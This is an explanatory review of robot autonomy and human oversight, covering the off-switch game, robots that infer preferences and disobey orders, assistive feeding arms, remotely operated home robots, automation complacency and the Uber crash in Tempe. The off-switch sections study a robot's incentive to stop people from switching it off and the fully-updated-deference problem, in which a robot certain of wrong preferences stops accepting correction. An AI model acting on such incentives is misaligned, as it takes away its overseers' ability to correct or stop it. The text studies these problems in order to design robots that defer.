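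The option with the most autonomy may not be the least work for people. If a supervisor would override the robot half the time, approving or refusing each action in advance could take less effort. The robot also has to get permission before it tries an action with more autonomy than people have already allowed. Basich and colleagues include this rule because a robot that experimented freely with its own level of autonomy might do something dangerous.

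One test of the idea used a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. In its first delivery, the robot asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions. By episode 150, it had stopped asking for approval. It did 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5 per cent to a person. This took about 275 pieces of feedback, all from help the robot needed anyway.

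A robot of this kind will not become more independent than its supervisor thinks it should be. If the supervisor underestimates it, the robot will keep asking for help it doesn't need. It may also fail to understand sensible feedback. Suppose a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and cannot tell them apart. A supervisor who approves only the push doors is consistent, but the approvals will seem random to the robot.

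### When a person can overrule the robot

People can also step in without being asked, by giving an order or pressing a stop button. A robot that only tries to complete its task has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it then couldn't finish. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* to find when a robot would do better to leave its off switch enabled.

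In their game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to get the best result for the person.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, they sometimes stop the good action and sometimes allow the bad one. Deferring is then worth

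0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

Deferring has a higher expected payoff than acting, which yields 4, as long as the person's chance of error, e, is below 0.3. This threshold equals the action's chance of being bad because the good and bad outcomes are equally large. In such cases, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be by acting. Waiting has no penalty in the original game, but if consulting the person reduces the payoff by 1, deferring is better only when e is below 0.2.

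The stakes affect which options the robot should consider. If the bad outcome were worth −100, acting at once would be worth −23, so the robot would never do it. It would choose between deferring and switching itself off, and deferring would be better if e were below about 0.19.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains when it is uncertain whether an action is good or bad, because it can learn from the person's choice. A robot that treated the use of its off switch as a random event would not have this reason to leave the switch working.

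The researchers also consider people who make more mistakes when less is at stake. A person allows an action worth U to them with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. When β is 5, the person misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the action again has a 0.7 chance of being good, the robot should defer when the action is worth +10 or −10, but act by itself when it is worth +1 or −1.

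*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises both this formula and the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve as typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

Some people make so many errors that a robot shouldn't defer to them. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A diner with a tremor might often press the wrong button, which would count as a high error rate in the game, but they still know what they want to eat, so the sensible response is to give them a better button.

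### Should a robot always obey?

A robot can learn what a person wants from their orders over time. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always follows the latest order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all their orders and acts to best satisfy those preferences. They call the extra reward the second robot earns over the obedient one its "autonomy advantage".

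Suppose a diner has chosen carrots before chicken at every meal for a month. One day their hand slips on the joystick and they select the chicken first. A robot arm that always obeys will serve the chicken, but one that takes the past month's choices into account may infer that the selection was a mistake and serve the carrots.

Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It does better if the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes gained more in the end, but the gains came more slowly because their orders were less reliable evidence of what they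 wanted.

### When the robot has the wrong model of a person

The diner may have chosen the chicken on purpose because today's carrots were cold. If the arm's model includes the type of food but not its temperature, the arm can't consider that explanation and may treat the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than if it simply obeyed.

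Including irrelevant features in the model, by contrast, made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend more complex models and, until those models are reliable, robots that err on the side of obedience.

One proposed way to detect that a robot's model is incomplete is to check whether it would obey a new person's first order. If the robot infers the preferences that best explain the orders so far, it should nearly always obey the first one, because a single order is usually easy to explain. A robot that sees reason to disobey first orders probably has an incomplete model, and should become more obedient.

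The off-switch game has a similar weakness, because the robot defers only if it is uncertain enough. Suppose an action has a 0.5 chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 0.95. The outcomes are still +10 and −10, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the true chance of 0.5, acting is worth 0 and deferring is worth 4, so the robot should have deferred and let the person correct it.

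In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as the robot learns and becomes more certain about what the person wants. This does little harm if the robot has learned the right preferences, but if it has become certain of the wrong ones, it no longer has a reason to accept correction. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

A robot can also misjudge how reliable people are. In the example where acting at once is worth 4, a robot that thinks the person errs 40 per cent of the time will act without deferring. If the person actually errs only 10 per cent of the time, deferring would have been worth 6. The error rate depends on what the person can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the players have incomplete information. A diner with good judgement may let the arm continue because they haven't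 noticed a fish bone on the fork.

These arguments come from mathematics and simulation, and they are based only on the result of each action. A diner may also care about being consulted. If acting without consulting the diner is 2 points worse for them, acting at once is worth only 2 points in the original example, and the arm should defer as long as the diner is wrong less than half the time.

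## Do the people a robot serves want it to act on its own?

A diner may want to be consulted even when the arm would choose well by itself. To find out how common this is, researchers have let people use robots with different amounts of autonomy and asked what they thought. The answers vary from person to person and depend heavily on who controls the robot when its user does not.

### Less effort, but no more satisfaction

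*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports a three-week trial with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. An earlier conference paper, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues), describes the set-up in more detail. Each person used a robot arm next to their wheelchair to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Most could not grasp any of the objects unaided.

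The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group steered the gripper manually, with separate commands for moving and turning it in each direction. The other group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm then moved to the object and grasped it on its own. Everyone had a one- to two-hour session each week.

By the end of the three weeks, both groups took about the same time on the tasks. The autonomous mode needed much less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied. Slides from the University of Central Florida, where the researchers developed the arm, report that the manual group was more satisfied, even though it performed less efficiently. Over the study, the manual users became noticeably faster and needed fewer commands, while the autonomous group's results mainly became more consistent.

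This may be because steering gave people something to do and get better at. Aman Behal, one of the researchers, made a similar point in Wired's *Quadriplegics Prefer Robot Arms on Manual, not Automatic* (2010). He said people like a Roomba to work automatically, but if you had to supervise it, "you'd get frustrated pretty quickly. Or bored."

The autonomous arm may also have disappointed its users. The slides suggest that it was slower and less convenient than they expected. If so, a quicker arm might have satisfied them without giving them more control. In the autonomous group, people who needed more time and more clicks were much less satisfied (correlations of −0.7 and −0.9), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.1 and −0.3). But correlations from such small groups are unreliable, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

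Each participant used only one mode, so nobody could say which they preferred. The satisfaction questionnaire measured how the arm affected people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, which is slightly different from preference. The trial is therefore good evidence that saving effort does not guarantee satisfaction, but much weaker evidence that people would rather steer the arm themselves.

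Some users also had more to gain from autonomy than others. The manual group had more difficulty with the lower shelf, but shelf height made no significant difference to the autonomous group. The researchers concluded that people with poor visual perception would need the autonomous mode.

### Which decisions do diners want to make?

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, asked ten people with mobility impairments to try a feeding arm. In its low-autonomy version, the diner chose a piece of fruit, whether the fork should go in vertically or at a tilt, how it should approach the mouth, and when. Three partially autonomous versions each left one of the last three decisions to the arm. Diners tried each of these versions once without an error and once with a deliberate error, from which the arm recovered after one try. Another eight people watched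 videos of an actor using the arm.

Neither group's ratings differed significantly between autonomy levels. The diners agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had used earlier. But automating a single decision did not seem to reduce that effort, and they slightly preferred the low-autonomy version for daily use. On average, they said they would tolerate failed pick-ups about 30 per cent of the time and failed deliveries to the mouth about 25 per cent. Nobody noticed the deliberate timing error, in which the arm waited an extra five seconds after the diner's mouth opened.

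Diners with more severe limitations gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy. Those questions asked about control over the meal, effort and willingness to use the arm every day, and the gap between the two groups did not depend significantly on the version, so the higher scores don't mean that these diners wanted more autonomy. They also rated the robot as more useful overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expected more from the robot.

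Even the low-autonomy arm planned and carried out every movement itself. One participant owned a robot arm with no autonomous features and estimated that steering it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The average trial in the study took 1.5 minutes. At those rates, a meal of 20 bites would take 15 hours with his arm and half an hour with the study's. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that some people can't realistically eat using full manual control.

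In their comments, the diners asked for very different amounts of control. One man with very little movement below the neck wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another wanted the arm to act on its own until it failed to pick something up, and then ask him what to do.

The same person may also want different things on different occasions. In another part of the study, the arm was fully autonomous and diners only had to tell it which food they wanted. They generally rated voice control higher when eating alone, and a web page on a tablet higher when eating with their carer. One diner said voice commands interrupted the conversation, although another found the tablet too distracting.

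### What a sample of ten can show

A study this small can easily miss a real preference. Suppose ten people try two versions of a robot and each picks a favourite. If people in general were evenly split, about 11 per cent of such studies would still find a split of eight to two or wider. At least nine of the ten must therefore agree for the result to be significant by the usual 5 per cent standard.

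If 70 per cent of all potential users prefer the version with less autonomy, the chance that at least nine of ten participants will choose it is only about 15 per cent, so most studies of this size would find no significant preference. Ratings contain more information than a single vote, but they have the same problem.

The feeding study is enough to show that some people with severe impairments want to give one command and others want to be asked, which refutes the assumption that everyone wants as much autonomy as possible. Its sample is too small to show that diners don't care how autonomous the arm is, or what proportion would choose each version. But small samples can reveal very large differences, such as the one between 45 minutes and a minute and a half.

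### Blending two commands

Handing over whole decisions is not the only way to divide control. Shared autonomy blends the person's command with the robot's, often by this weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

Here α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the person steers alone, and at 1 the robot does.

For example, suppose a person pushes a joystick to move the arm to the right at 10 centimetres per second. The software calculates that the object is further forward, so its own command is 6 centimetres per second to the right and 8 forward. With α = 0.5, the output is

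- to the right: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8
- forward: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4

The arm moves about 27 degrees away from the direction the person is pushing. The angle is about 13 degrees with α = 0.25 and 53 degrees with α = 1.

The formula causes problems if the software misidentifies the object the person wants. If the person pushes right while the software commands the same speed to the left, the two commands cancel out at α = 0.5 and the arm doesn't move. At higher values of α, the arm moves away from where the person wants it to go. Many systems therefore increase α only as the software's confidence in its prediction of the person's goal rises.

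Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how this blending feels. They asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to objects with a joystick. The software blended only the direction of movement, while the joystick set the speed. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so people could start and stop the arm even at α = 1.

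First, participants grasped a small can with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, without knowing which. After each grasp, they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As α rose, the arm took a shorter path to the can, but people's sense of agency fell. Across 120 grasps, path length and sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52.

The improvement in performance is unsurprising, because the robot's command always pointed straight at the can. The fall in agency is more informative, because people felt less in control even though the software never had to guess which object they wanted and always helped them towards it. The loss was not inevitable, since in some grasps with a high α the arm took a nearly ideal path and people still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

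Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor this problem by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement (27 degrees in the example above). Larger angles tended to go with a weaker sense of agency. The robot could then reduce its assistance when the angle became too large, although the experiment did not test such a system.

### How much help did people choose?

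In the second part of the experiment, participants could set α themselves with a dial while they grasped a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3 per cent and exactly 0 in 4.7 per cent.

The dial started at 0.5, an equal split, in every trial, and participants never changed it in two thirds of them. Many may have left it alone because turning a dial while steering takes effort, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge, so it would be wrong to conclude that people prefer an equal split.

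The trials at the two ends of the scale are more revealing, because people had to turn the dial to reach them. They chose almost complete robot control about four times as often as purely manual control, even though more robot control had made them feel less in charge in the first part. The researchers had told them that speed didn't matter, so they weren't trying to save time. It seems that people value a strong sense of agency but will often trade it for an easier task.

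Other users have made the opposite trade-off. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier shared-autonomy experiment in which people set the blend of human and robot control themselves. Even after trying the best-performing setting, they chose ones that performed worse. The 24 participants in the dial experiment came from a university's general recruitment pool, and most were under 31. The researchers caution that disabled people may experience agency differently.

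### When somebody else has control

When a robot takes over from its user, it may be acting on its own, or another person may be controlling it. In Yang and colleagues' survey on household robots, third-party involvement reduced people's sense of agency more than autonomous action did. The third party could be a hired operator or the manufacturer that wrote the robot's program.

Compared with a robot that users steer themselves, autonomous action alone lowers the predicted rating by 0.9 points on the survey's five-point scale, and a third party alone lowers it by 2.0. Together they lower it by 1.9, because their effects overlap.

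Ratings of sense of agency fell by only 0.9 points for a robot that learned from its user's demonstrations. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves, although the predicted rating for such a robot was still slightly below the middle of the scale.

Trust also made a large difference. People who said they trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which would put a remotely operated robot roughly level with one the user had taught.

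The respondents also ranked the robots for six chores, and their preferences depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most favoured the fully autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

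Respondents were more divided about having a robot feed a dog or play a board game with a sick mother. The most common first choice was to steer the robot themselves, but some preferred a hired operator to an autonomous robot because they wanted a human involved. One compared the operator to a pet sitter. Others did not want a stranger to see inside their home, even for simple chores. In the plant and mail scenarios, more than a third of respondents raised concerns about security or trust, such as an operator reading the address on a parcel.

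### Home robots with remote operators

These concerns now apply to a real product. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, is selling a humanoid household robot called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic chores by themselves. For anything the robot hasn't learned, owners can book a session of what the company calls Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot using a virtual-reality headset.

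NEO was slow in an early press demonstration, even though a person steered all of its movements remotely. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

1X says that operators can connect only after the owner has scheduled a session and let them in by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while an operator is connected. The company also promises to blur people in the video and lets owners mark rooms that the robot must not enter. But as SMARTmania points out, blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on a table. And if owners bar the robot from the bathroom, it can't clean there.

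The operators finish the chores, and their sessions also provide training data. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes so that the company can improve the robot. 1X says sharing data is optional. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X presents remote operation as a temporary step towards full autonomy, and that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree has also told customers to expect remote operation for most tasks.

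It is unclear how temporary this step will be. TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* says that 1X expected to automate a large share of NEO's functions in 2026, but warned that they might be unreliable at first. According to Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), the first American homes were still due to receive NEO at the end of the year, with operators handling the more complicated tasks. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (25 October 2026) describes the robot as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset. SMARTmania reports that a Californian factory has begun production and that customers outside the United States must wait until at least 2027.

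NEO's owners can therefore choose between a robot that runs the manufacturer's program and one steered by the manufacturer's employee. Yang and colleagues' respondents felt the weakest sense of agency under two similar arrangements. In that survey, however, the operator could log in whenever the robot was on. Owners who decide when to admit the operator may feel more in control, though they approve only the session, not each movement.

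Defenders of remote operation argue that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes. The comparison is fair for a booked session with a trusted company, but a cleaner does not usually record the visit to train a product, and a hacker cannot take over a cleaner's eyes and hands. NEO's owners can avoid having a stranger operate the robot by steering it themselves with a headset, but then they spend their own time on the chore. Steering it themselves would be most useful when they are away from home.

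### More assistance, better grasps

People can get less done with a robot when more is left to them, even though the studies so far might suggest that designers should leave as much as possible to the user. In *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping*, Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues (2012) asked 48 people, few of whom knew much about robots, to pick up household objects by controlling a distant robot with a computer mouse. Each person used one of four methods and had ten minutes in each of three scenes: a cluttered table, the same table with fragile-looking vases, and a full shelf. The table gives the average number of objects grasped in ten minutes, adjusted for participants' experience with video games.

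| What the person did | Objects grasped |
|---|---|
| Dragged the gripper all the way to the object | 3.7 |
| Set one position at a time and approved each move | 3.1 |
| Set the final grasp and let the robot plan the path | 6.2 |
| Picked or adjusted a grasp that the robot suggested | 6.1 |

Inexperienced users grasped far more objects when the robot planned the path. They also had fewer serious collisions than those who dragged the gripper directly with a mouse, even though the planning software caused seven serious collisions.

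Suggesting grasps as well brought no further benefit, and on the crowded shelf people did worse with suggestions than when they set the grasp themselves. The software checked whether the arm could reach a position without colliding, but not whether the object would stay in the gripper. Some people trusted the suggestions too much and often approved grasps without checking that themselves. Others trusted the software too little and changed a good grasp into a bad one.

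The additional assistance did not significantly reduce people's reported workload, and it did not make the task more boring. The most boring method was the second, in which people had to wait for the arm to make each move they had approved.

Leeper and colleagues did not measure sense of agency, and their participants were not relying on the robot for their own needs. Even with the most automated method, the person still chose the object and approved the grasp, so the experiment provides strong evidence for automating the path of a robot's arm but little evidence about whether a robot should choose what its user eats.

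### Taking over when the robot fails

A user may be happy for a robot to act autonomously if they can take over when it goes wrong. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues designed the feeding arm in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* around this idea. Diners control it through a web page on their own phone or tablet. They tap the food they want in a camera image, and the arm picks it up and brings it to their mouth when they are ready. They can pause the arm at any time and choose what it should do next, or steer it directly. They can also tell it not to wait for their approval at certain points.

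Five people with motor impairments each used the system to eat a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria, as did a community researcher with quadriplegia who had helped design it. The arm picked up food in 65 to 88 per cent of attempts, depending on the diner. The typical time for a bite ranged from 1 minute to almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

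Diners resolved 47 problems themselves during these six meals, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move the plate or restart the software. These totals make the system look somewhat better than it was, because one man resolved 22 of the 47 problems and had frequent trouble with full-screen pop-ups on his phone. One woman resolved only two problems herself, and researchers stepped in ten times during her meal. Even so, diners generally felt more independent and more in control of their meal than when a carer fed them. Only one reported a workload above the average in other NASA-TLX studies.

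Steering the arm directly became important when the community researcher used it at home, where he ate ten meals over five days. In some lighting, the camera could not detect his face reliably, and he did not want the fork coming near his eyes. He first tried steering it to his mouth with a series of small movements, which was tiring. He then changed the arm's resting position so that one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork straight to him.

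The arm picked up at least 80 per cent of bites autonomously in only five of the ten meals. In the others, he combined its automatic movements with his own steering. Sometimes he let the arm move above the food, paused it and did the rest himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the arm had just kept failing, but with this system "it is within my control".

He was happy to adjust the arm's position and to steer it when necessary, but he did not want to do the technical preparation. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the software's map of nearby obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that".

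This was the experience of one man, who helped design the system and co-authored the paper. Researchers set up the robot before each meal and stayed nearby. He thought carers might reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up. But the trial shows how adjustable autonomy can help a robot complete a meal that a fully autonomous arm would have failed to deliver.

He had to watch the arm even when it was working properly. He could eat with the television on, because he could listen to the programme while keeping his eyes on the fork. He had also hoped to eat while he worked, but had to give that up partly because he could not read his screen and watch the arm at the same time.

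## How well can people supervise a robot that seldom fails?

The man who ate ten meals at home with the feeding arm had to watch the fork even when the arm was working properly. A carer who watches it for a diner has the same job and less reason to stay alert. If the arm makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 bites, a diner who takes 60 bites a day will face one about every 17 days, and the carer has to notice it and press the stop button within a second or two. As the arm improves, mistakes become rarer and the carer gets less practice at dealing with them.

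### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem of supervising automation in process plants, where operators control variables such as temperature and flow, and on flight decks. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. These tasks can become harder once the easy parts of the job are automated.

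An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output rises smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects too far, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may control the process like a novice again. When the output swings, they also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they are least likely to have it.

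Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. She based her argument on earlier studies and ran no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how large these effects are.

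### Awareness, skill, trust and vigilance

Supervisors can fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Loss of awareness means not knowing what is happening now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. Even a skilled carer who looks up only when an alarm sounds won't know that the diner has been coughing since the soup, which a carer doing the feeding would have noticed.

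Supervisors lose skills over weeks or months. They get worse at physical tasks, such as steering the fork, and at diagnosing faults, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. A carer can know that the arm has jammed and still not remember how to free it.

Overtrust is a mistaken belief about the robot, and long periods of good performance encourage it. In Leeper and colleagues' experiment, overtrust led some people to approve suggested grasps without checking them.

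Even someone who distrusts the robot can stop paying attention to it. Citing laboratory studies from the 1940s and 1950s, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators record the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm is better, but somebody has to notice if it breaks.

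Automation can also hide a fault from an attentive supervisor. If a plant develops a leak, the controller may compensate by pumping harder, so the readings look normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. She also points out that a person can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more information than they do. At best, they can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

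### What changes as automation increases

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using rules taken from experts. They varied how much of the decision the program made, then had it fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure, and their awareness depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they read somebody else's decision than when they work one out themselves. The measured effect was slower decisions, which matter much more when supervising a moving robot than when planning a route.

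*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates later functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' model (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), or does more of the work within one function. The researchers looked at workload, awareness, and performance both when the automation worked and when it failed.

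More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people less aware of what was happening and worse at coping with failures. These problems were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. If a robot arm only labels the food on a camera image, the carer still has to decide what happens next, and so has to keep thinking about the meal. Once the arm also chooses the bite, the carer can stop thinking about the meal until something goes wrong.

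*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an automation conundrum in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to be able to take over. The rate of uncaught mistakes is the robot's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the supervisor misses, so a more reliable robot isn't necessarily more dangerous.

Suppose the arm errs once in 100 bites and the carer misses 10 per cent of its errors. One error then goes uncaught every 1,000 bites. If a better arm errs once in 1,000 bites but the carer misses half of its errors, one goes uncaught every 2,000 bites. The meal is only twice as safe, although the arm is ten times more reliable. The better arm would be more dangerous only if the carer's miss rate rose more than tenfold, which is impossible here because a tenfold rise from 10 per cent would already mean missing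 every error.

A designer who expects the carer to keep catching 90 per cent of errors would predict one uncaught error in 10,000 bites, when the actual figure is five. Because of that mistake, the designer could leave out a sensor that stops the fork.

### Is the effect real outside the laboratory?

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room and didn't find it. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple experiments can't predict how people will perform in real plants. They would rather study realistic work first and draw design principles from it.

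The dispute is part of a longer one about whether levels of automation are useful to designers. David Kaber, who had run some of the early experiments, worried that individual studies showed inconsistent trends. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of his concerns. After the control-room results appeared, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues argued that the experiment had not properly tested the effect.

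The absence of a trade-off in one realistic study is weak evidence that none exists, because experiments with professional operators are usually small. But the laboratory results may not apply to professional operators. Nuclear operators regularly practise emergencies in simulators, a remedy Bainbridge recommends, so they may avoid the losses that untrained people suffer. The laboratory results probably apply better to a carer using a feeding arm or the owner of a household robot, who will have had little training and may never have seen the robot fail.

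### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction, published in 2019.

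| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software identified an imminent collision and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow down |
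| 0.02 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, which happened at about 39 miles per hour.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

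Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. At 43 miles per hour, the car was about 23 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the system was allowed, would have stopped the car in about 26 metres, so it would still have hit her, but at less than 20 miles per hour.

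The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, around the time the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before it. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

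Uber had removed two other protections. Its test cars had carried two employees until a few months before the crash, when the company cut this to one. The second person's main job was to record how the system performed, but they could also have noticed a colleague watching television. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

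The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver oversight among the contributing factors. The cars had cameras pointed at the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

The crash fits overtrust and failing vigilance better than lost skill, because any driver can brake for a pedestrian. It is a single case, and the operator's phone use makes it an extreme one. But Uber had left one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and relied on that person alone to catch a kind of error its software was bound to make.

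### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Many drivers now have a similar job, because partial automation steers the car and controls its speed while they are supposed to watch the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so the driver still has to look at the road. Highly automated driving also steers, so the driver can do something else. Both free some of the driver's attention. Drivers who did other things were less aware of the situation with either kind of automation than when driving manually. But drivers who were told to look out for objects, or had a reason to, could be more aware than manual drivers.

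When people supervise automation in real cars, some of their attention goes to other things. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles using Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or roughly one every three miles. That number overstates their inattention, because in about half the warnings the driver had a hand on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough for the car to detect.

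The evidence on mental workload is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable level of workload under partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Both results could be right for different drivers, because a driver who watches the road conscientiously may be working about as hard as one who steers.

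Warnings help only if they leave enough time to react. In a driving simulator, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those who had only five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A supervisor has to keep watching a robot unless it can predict its own failures several seconds ahead.

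### When two are worse than one

Adding a human supervisor may not improve on what a machine does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

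Adding an AI usually improved people's results when they were better than the AI at the task, but adding people usually made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent, but people using the AI's advice were right 69 per cent of the time, because they overruled the AI too often when it was right. A person who is worse than an AI at a task is often also bad at telling when the AI is wrong.

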